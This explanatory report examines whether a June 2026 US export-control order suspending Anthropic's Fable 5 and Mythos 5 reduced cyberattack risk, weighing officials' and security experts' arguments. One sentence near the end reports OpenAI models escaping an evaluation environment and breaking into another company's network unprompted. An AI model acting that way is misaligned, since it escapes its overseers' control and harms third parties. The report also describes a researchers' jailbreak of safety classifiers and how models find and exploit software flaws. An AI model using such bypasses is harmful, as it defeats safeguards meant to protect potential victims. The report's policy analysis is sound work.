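# Whether a Government Order to Suspend a Commercial AI Model Reduces Cybersecurity Risk: Expert Assessments

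## The June 2026 order and the terms needed to judge it

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models it had launched three days earlier. Officials feared that outsiders could use the models for cyberattacks. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, Americans included. Commerce allowed some US organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and dropped the licence requirement on 30 June. Export controls are rules that require a licence before a technology passes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) counted this as the first time the US government had enforced such controls against access to an AI model.

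A suspension order is a government instruction, in any legal form, that causes users to lose access to a model already on sale. The June 2026 order affected two frontier models, meaning models among the most capable available at the time. Whether it lowered the risk of attack depends partly on what such models can do, where they run, and exactly what Commerce required.

### How a model finds a flaw and exploits it

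A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. One common kind occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but does not check the input's length. An input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run their own instructions. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Security specialists call a vulnerability a "zero-day" when the software's maker does not yet know about it and so has had no time to fix it.

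Models that read and write program code can do much of this work in a loop. The model searches a program's source code for assumptions that an outsider could break, for instance that a name never exceeds 64 characters or that a user has already logged in. It then proposes an input that would break one. If it has tools for running programs, it tries the input, reads the error message and revises its guess. A crash usually confirms the flaw. Building the exploit takes longer because the model has to work out what the crash lets an outsider control and find a way past the operating system's protections. It often also has to chain several flaws together because one alone doesn't give an outsider enough control. Most attempts fail, but the model can make many of them for little money.

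An exploit is only one part of an attack. The intruder must first learn what machines and software the target runs (reconnaissance) and, once inside, move from the first machine to more valuable ones (lateral movement). In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic described its newest models as strong at these stages too, and warned that they could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. The company has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but little in describing them as dangerous, an assessment a regulator shared three days later.

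Defenders need the same skill, because a company cannot repair a flaw that nobody has found, and a demonstration exploit is the usual way to convince engineers that a flaw is real and should be fixed first. A defender and an attacker may type the same request and receive the same answer, so a filter that checks only the request has little basis for distinguishing them. The defender then reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it before anyone makes it public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, while the attacker exploits it.

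Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond what available tools already provide. Even a model that is very good at finding flaws gives little uplift if free tools find the same ones. Substitution is switching to another model or tool when one becomes unavailable.

### Where the model runs

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model), and receive only the answers. The provider can therefore filter requests, keep records and cut off users. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can stop offering the download, but nobody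 can recall existing copies, and anyone who has one can remove the safeguards.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because they are hosted models. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models had until then escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. A suspension order therefore reaches only part of the market.

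### One model, two products

Anthropic did not put its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners in April 2026. They received it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving vetted organisations its strongest cyber-capable models for defence. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners who already had the earlier model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

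Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. When the classifiers flagged a Fable 5 user's request as involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user. The classifiers also flagged distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. According to Anthropic's early figures, fewer than 5% of sessions were flagged. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. Arrangements like this, which give users different levels of capability depending on who they are and what they need, are called access tiers. Anthropic kept all traffic on both products for 30 days so that staff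 could review it for misuse.

In Anthropic's own evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those evaluations was trying to bypass the classifiers, which is the case that matters. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the "safety margin", the many probably harmless requests that the company deliberately set its classifiers to refuse. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. Because Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's underlying abilities, a universal cyber jailbreak would give its user something close to Mythos 5 without the vetting.

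Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak through a bug bounty, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic disclosed this at launch. Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accurately wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, but it left out UK AISI's progress. It also wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present for any provider.

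### The eighteen days

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of frontier models. The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed on sale throughout.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and for two weeks neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 had any customers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Commerce approved Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The final letter, on 30 June, cleared Fable 5, and Anthropic put it back on sale the next day.

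| Date (2026) | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | General public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic shuts both models down | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed US organisations for Mythos 5 | None | Listed organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
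| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models | None | Listed organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; talks continue on other partners |

The controls lasted 18 days. Users lost access to Fable 5 for slightly longer, while the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were without it for about two weeks. The remaining Glasswing partners, some of them outside the United States, did not regain Mythos 5 immediately when the controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when to restore their access.

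### The legal instrument

Commerce acted through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally controls a technology by writing a public rule or adding an entry to a list. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that rulemaking involves. BIS had earlier used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had gone through no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

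Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick invoked that risk but gave Anthropic no specifics. The law firm note Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for the risk in the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using a provision tied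 to particular countries to justify a requirement covering every foreign person.

Bloomberg obtained the text of Lutnick's letter, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

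The phrase "foreign person" largely determined whom the order affected. In the regulations, it covers companies not incorporated in the United States and individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, whether they are in the country or abroad. It applies inside the country because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa was therefore in the same position as a user in Toronto. So were Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

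It is harder to say whether using a hosted model is an export at all. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, never the model itself. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website after the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares model access to object code, the form of a program that a machine executes. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a determined engineer can recover the source code from it. Commerce might argue that access amounts to release because foreign laboratories can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay replies that the chance of distilling a model is no better reason to treat access as a release than the chance of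 recovering source code is to control object code.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and an answer containing the information needed to build an attack tool arguably fits that definition. That would support controlling some of the models' outputs, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot block those outputs, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not specify any category of output.

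The one customer lawsuit over the order ended before a court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Congress has not settled the matter either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, had still not become law in mid-November. In a rule in force since 19 November, BIS asserted a similar power over remote use of advanced chips in data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also deleted an entry on the control list for the weights of the most advanced models. The administration had never enforced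 that entry.

### What Commerce required and what Anthropic chose

The operative sentence of the Commerce order, as published, requires licences for foreign use. The order did not impose a general shutdown, as the summary in CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* states explicitly. Because Anthropic held no licence, the order effectively banned foreign use as soon as it arrived, but American citizens could lawfully have kept using the models.

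Anthropic says it cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. This is believable, because an internet address may show where users are but not their nationality, and many requests come through other firms' software from people Anthropic has never dealt with. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes, a figure from lawyers who had acted for a plaintiff against the order. Guessing a user's nationality wrongly risked prosecution. Reddie suggests in passing that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It did make the disruption visible to every customer at once.

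The 26 June letter is better evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff. Once Commerce waived the nationality rule inside the named organisations, Anthropic no longer had to check their users' nationality and could begin reconnecting them. The worldwide shutdown therefore seems to have resulted more from the broad wording of the original order than from any preference of Anthropic's. It remains unknown how soon the company could have built a nationality check for, say, its largest American customers. It is fair to count the whole shutdown among the order's effects, though a differently drafted order would have cut off less access.

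In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique. It had also committed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments. Spencer Fane complains that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

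### What would count as success

An order is effective if fewer attacks succeed than would have without it. Its net benefit is the number of attacks that fail or never begin because attackers lack the model, minus the number that succeed because defenders lack it. For example, a shutdown that stops ten intrusions is ineffective if twelve others succeed through flaws that defenders would have used the model to repair. A plain count treats a break-in at a hospital like one at a bakery, so the comparison must also weigh severity where the evidence allows.

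The order's effect on risk is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed on sale under its launch safeguards while Anthropic kept patching jailbreaks as they surfaced. Improvements that the order forced count in its favour. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic reports, found them "extraordinarily strong". The order gets credit for the classifier only to the extent that Anthropic would not have built it anyway, or would have built it later. The comparison must also extend past 30 June, because a flaw that a defender failed to find during the suspension may let an intruder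 in months later.

The net effect on risk also differs between the two products. Mythos 5 was provided to vetted defenders, so withdrawing it took little from attackers unless a partner had leaked it or given the wrong people access. Fable 5 was open to anyone, including attackers, but had classifiers. How much attackers lost when it was withdrawn depends on how much a jailbreak could extract and on what else was available that week.

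## What security specialists and officials said for and against the order

Before Commerce sent its letter, officials and Anthropic were arguing over how much the Amazon researchers' bypass would help an attacker. Security specialists joined the argument over the following weekend, and nearly all those who spoke under their own names opposed the order. Most of the officials who explained the order spoke anonymously and discussed evidence they did not publish.

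### The officials' account of 12 June

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and previously advised the White House on AI, made the fullest public defence of the order. On 13 June he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. He also accused the company of inconsistency for lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon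 and then calling a way to unlock it minor.

Unnamed officials gave Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, a similar but more detailed account. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with the White House on 11 June. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and felt they had "proof". In three calls on 12 June, they urged Amodei to take the model down and work with the government on a fix. He defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information. One official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

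A person close to Anthropic told the same reporters that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source said Amodei's conversations took place after the government had announced that it would impose the controls. Both sides' accounts are consistent with Amodei having declined to withdraw the model that afternoon, but they conflict on whether officials asked him to while the decision was still open. Sacks is a weak witness on that point because he gave his version as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, and Cai and Haslett do not name him among those on the calls.

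Nobody disputed that the technique worked. Amodei argued that it unlocked something specific, and Anthropic maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would produce the same result. If the NSA's "proof" showed only that the bypass worked, it did not address Amodei's argument. That would have required a finding that a jailbroken Fable 5 gave attackers uplift, and none of the officials quoted claimed that the NSA had made one.

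Amazon's part in the affair helps the government's case in one respect. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. But the order covered only Anthropic's models, and the same source reports that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models.

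The officials' position is stronger as a judgement made under uncertainty than as a finding about one bypass. Anthropic had itself warned for months that models of this class were dangerous in the wrong hands. Within two days of launch an outside team got past the safeguards, and nobody knew how far others could extend the technique. Suspending a hosted model is reversible, unlike a theft of bank or hospital records. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that the deciding issue was Anthropic's lack of seriousness, and that a fix or a pause in access would have averted the order. Seriousness is a reasonable consideration if one expects more bypasses, because the provider's speed in closing them then matters more than the content of the first.

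### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that it took only hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a test together through Project Glasswing. The official said Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA declined to comment. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually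 happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that it would be a mistake to read the remark literally, and that the result surely depended on combining Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

Two specialists narrowed the claim further in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Jake Williams said an attacker has to get onto a classified network before flaws inside it are useful. Adrian Sanabria said the evidence since Mythos's release showed it needed an expert's direction to find significant security issues. Both points are more reassuring about ordinary criminals than about a foreign intelligence service, which has its own experts and can spend years trying to get inside such a network.

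Warner cited the test before the order existed, to argue for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. On 4 August he and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration that it may have been responding to real security concerns, but they objected to its opaque and ad hoc methods (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

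His evidence also concerns Mythos as used by government testers. It shows why a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would be serious, but not that the Amazon technique came close to one. If the model could find flaws in the systems the government guards most closely, hospitals and banks had good reason to want it to search their own.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

A different justification emerged on 13 June. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it prohibits use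 of its products from within China.

This report may stem from a better-documented dispute. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite *The Washington Post*, one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and the episode damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that *Wired* identified the firm as SK Telecom, whose access ended days before the order. SK Telecom denied any ties to China. In *Wired*'s *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*, a person close to Anthropic said the company regarded SK Telecom's access and the Amazon findings as separate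 issues. It remains unclear whether SK Telecom was Albergotti's "China-linked group".

If a hostile group did have Mythos, that would be the best available reason to restrict Mythos 5, which partners used without the cyber safeguards. It would also fit the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in his letter. But a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut off the telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. A leak from a Glasswing partner would also be a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the general public.

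The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By that account, part of the government already wanted an order, and the Amazon bypass provided the occasion for it. "Reluctantly" may therefore describe some officials better than others.

The NSA's reported position is the closest thing to specialist support for the order, and the agency has not explained it publicly. No named security specialist defended the order in the sources gathered on the episode. An AFP report in Japan Today names Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen among its defenders, but neither works in security. Some specialists may have supported or accepted the order without saying so publicly. People who had seen classified evidence could not describe it, and those who thought the order tolerable had little reason to campaign for it.

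### The open letter and its signatories

On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and a group of colleagues sent Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* asking them to lift the controls.

The signatories accepted much of the officials' premise. They wrote that AI had made it far easier to find flaws and write exploits, and that Mythos-class models were quite good at both, but they denied that these models were uniquely good. Many of them used other companies' models and open ones every day for security audits and red-teaming, in which specialists test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. They estimated that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones and thought the Chinese government probably had stronger systems in private.

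They then said that the research that prompted the order dealt, as they understood it, with whether a given piece of code was insecure, which any model must be able to judge to write secure code. They said the same abilities were available in GPT-5.5, in Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models and in Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model. They added that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day, and that Anthropic was already addressing the research. They concluded that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and asked that any future regulation follow open scientific and legal procedures.

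*Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* reports that the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on 15 June (Ortutay, 2026). Sacks had already rejected the idea that the jailbreak was simple or minor, but he gave no technical reasons. The government could have replied more strongly that if several models can do the same dangerous thing, that may be a reason to restrict more of them, as Jassy's warning to Bessent suggested. The signatories would answer that an American order cannot restrict the Chinese models.

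The letter's signatories knew from daily work what other models could do, so their agreement on that subject is useful evidence. Their views on the Amazon paper are weaker evidence because almost none of them had read it. They also offered no data on how many attackers had tried Fable 5, what those attackers had obtained from it, or what they used after it was suspended.

Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on the Sunday evening, and Ortutay counted more than 100 on Monday 15 June. By about 16 June, SC Media found 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Many senior people held the view strongly enough to sign, but the counts do not measure what share of the profession agreed, because signatories chose themselves and specialists who disagreed could only stay off the list. Estimating that share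 would take a survey of a representative sample, and the sources gathered include none.

Many of the signatories build or sell security products, or rely on AI models for their work. They include the chief executive, the head of security and the chief technology officer of the security company Sophos. Such people are worse off without a strong model, but their work also qualifies them to judge the effects of losing it. Other signatories had reasons to favor the order, including an engineer at Google, which competes with Anthropic, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Signatories listed their employers for reference only and did not sign on their employers' behalf.

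### The outsider who had read the paper

Katie Moussouris, who signed the letter, runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She had better evidence than the other critics because she had read the disputed research paper. Anthropic had given it to her privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* says that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. It describes Fable 5's output as the routine repair work that defenders ask for every day, and says the researchers needed several manual steps to get it. Planted and known flaws are a sensible basis for a test because the researchers can check the answers. However, success on them does not show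 that a model can find previously unknown flaws in well-guarded software, the ability officials feared most.

Moussouris was less consistent about whether the technique was a bypass. In her post, she denied that it was. In remarks to TechCrunch, included in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, she called it "a guardrail bypass technique" and added that other models often don't need one because they don't refuse the plain request. Her second account is more useful because it fits what both sides said. The researchers did get past Fable 5's refusal, as the officials said, and users of other models could get the same thing by asking, as Anthropic said.

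She also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and would only weaken the model for defenders by trying. As she expected, Anthropic's new classifier led to more refusals of harmless requests. But by Anthropic's own figures, it also stopped the technique almost every time, which supports Sacks's view that the problem was easy to resolve.

Her account may be biased, because Anthropic chose her to read the paper, and a company in a dispute with its government is unlikely to pick a hostile reader. Her business is also coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from an earlier set of export controls. But she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the body she was criticising, and she described the paper specifically enough for Amazon or the government to contradict her. Amazon would not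 discuss its exchanges with officials. A single reader selected by one party is weak evidence for a technical conclusion, but no reader on the government's side has been publicly named.

### Foreign partners and a blunt instrument

Some critics thought the order would do harm whatever the paper contained. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that banks and other critical services should scan their own systems with the best AI available. He said US security also depends on the defences of counterparties in allied countries. An intruder who enters a European bank through a flaw the bank might have found can move through shared networks to American banks.

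The officials' complaint about SK Telecom is in effect a reply to Swire's argument, although they did not present it as one. Each foreign organisation with Mythos can use it to secure its own network, but also adds a place from which the model might leak. Which effect is larger depends on how well Anthropic vets its partners. Swire's argument applies mainly to Mythos, which organisations overseas were receiving for defensive work. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and its classifiers diverted many security requests to a weaker model.

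Swire also believed that the administration really wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models, and that it used export law because that was the tool available. The text of the order left Americans free to use them. The officials' accounts support Swire's view for Fable 5. Sacks says that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the model or take it down altogether, and Cai and Haslett's sources say the same.

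Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, called the restriction a "very blunt instrument". He expected people to find ways round an outright ban, which would leave the authorities with less control than before. He also feared that foreign customers would stop relying on American companies and turn to Chinese ones. That would primarily be a commercial loss, but it would also affect security, because customers who move to an open-weight model are no longer subject to the American provider's filters and misuse checks. The administration responded that it never meant the order to last, and Sacks wrote that it wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible. The order lasted 18 days, which gave people little time to build the workarounds Woodward predicted. His point about suppliers depends more on whether customers expect another order than on how long this one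 lasted.

Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, was also worried about hidden workarounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), she said a blunt restriction could also slow repairs and split security teams that include foreign nationals. An unnamed lawyer in the same report said laboratories might stop taking part in the government's voluntary testing of new models if they see officials act on findings that a model's maker considers wrong, which would leave officials knowing less about the next dangerous model.

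### Whether the models are dangerous at all

The critics agreed that the government should lift the order but disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Some of their arguments against the order undermine one another.

The strongest criticism came from James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). In a piece for CEPA after the controls had ended, he called the ban irrelevant and the increase in risk overstated. He argued that commercial software has always been full of exploitable flaws and that people have used automated tools to find them for years. He also wrote that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States, whose advantage lies more in the skill of its operators than in their tools. China had announced programs with effects similar to those of Mythos, so in his view the order denied it little. Lewis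 suspected that Anthropic's warnings were partly publicity. He wrote that if intelligence agencies held real evidence of danger, the government should have released some of it.

Officials could answer that Warner's remark was evidence of this kind, though he relayed it second-hand and another official soon qualified it. Lewis also repeats estimates that Mythos does in hours what takes other tools weeks. That speed matters when an attacker is trying to exploit a flaw before defenders fix it. His argument is stronger for rival states, which already have skilled staff and good tools, than for criminals who have neither.

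Lewis thought the order failed because the threat was small, but other opponents considered the threat serious. Gloster said that defenders had limited time to build resilience before attackers made full use of frontier AI, and that the order left them less. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, thought the order failed because the threat was already everywhere. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had just used a weaker Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine", locking its files as an extortionist would. He concluded that the government should press organisations to harden their systems, since criminals do not care about export rules.

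The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer also opposed the order, but he accused some signatories of the open letter of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat, SC Media reports. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". This is a real difficulty, because defenders lose little from the suspension if rival models are nearly as good as Mythos, but if Mythos is much better, attackers who might have gained access to it lose something as well. Korman also noted that most defenders never had access to Mythos, because Anthropic kept it within Project Glasswing.

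The best argument for the signatories' position comes from Edgard Capdevielle of the security company Nozomi Networks, whom SC Media quotes separately. He said defenders must assume that their adversaries already have frontier models or something almost as powerful, and that policy binds defenders but not attackers. A hospital's security team may need weeks of approvals before it can adopt another supplier's model, while a criminal can change tools the same evening. Losing the same model can therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, but only if the attackers can get comparable help elsewhere.

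In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Sophos signed it, according to a post of the same title by its chief technology officer (Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*). He had also signed the June letter, which is compatible with the forecast because its signatories never said that AI attacks were harmless. The forecast is much harder to reconcile with Lewis's view. OpenAI and Sophos both sell cyber defence products, so they have reason to stress the need for cyber defence.

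A few people objected to the procedure but did not rule out an order of some kind. According to Japan Today, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote on X that a functioning administration would simply have asked for more testing or stronger safeguards before release. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law.

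Josh Kamdjou, founder of the email security company Sublime Security, came closest to saying when withdrawal would be justified. He told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos should not necessarily be restricted yet, but that a time might come when models could do serious harm to American companies. He saw a huge gap between understanding a vulnerability and the later steps of turning it into a weapon, running an operation and achieving an objective. By his reasoning, a model that only finds flaws should stay available, and the case for restriction grows as models take over those later steps.

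That gap may have been narrower than it looked in June. In July, OpenAI models escaped their environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being told to, as Warner and his colleagues reminded the administration in their August letter. No criminal was directing those models, and they were not Anthropic's, but they carried out a real intrusion, which Kamdjou had distinguished from finding the flaw.

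## When removing one model reduces the risk of attack

Kamdjou would restrict a model once it could do serious harm, while Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to what other models could already do. These two tests can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. The government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer (2026) described both in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, three days after the order. Under an incremental-risk standard, officials ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary can do with tools available elsewhere. Under a capability standard, they act because a model has a dangerous ability, even if other tools have it too. Hoefer expects the incremental-risk standard to keep controls rare. The capability standard could cover nearly every frontier model, because nearly all of them can do something that somebody could call sensitive.

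Neither standard fits the June order neatly. A consistent capability standard would not have allowed GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to stay on sale if, as critics said, they could do the same things as the suspended model. An incremental standard would have required officials to compare the suspended model with those two, and they published no comparison. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the administration also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears, and lifted both restrictions at the end of June. This favours the capability reading, since it suggests that officials may have been worried more about a level of ability at the top of the market than about one company. Holding back a rival's newest model also makes a suspension more effective, because it leaves attackers with poorer substitutes.

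### The incremental-risk standard

An order to suspend a model changes the risk of attack only by the difference between what attackers do with that model and what they would do with the best alternative. The incremental standard is therefore the right one for predicting the effect of a single order. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied an early version of it to automated searches for vulnerabilities and judged that open models added little risk at the time.

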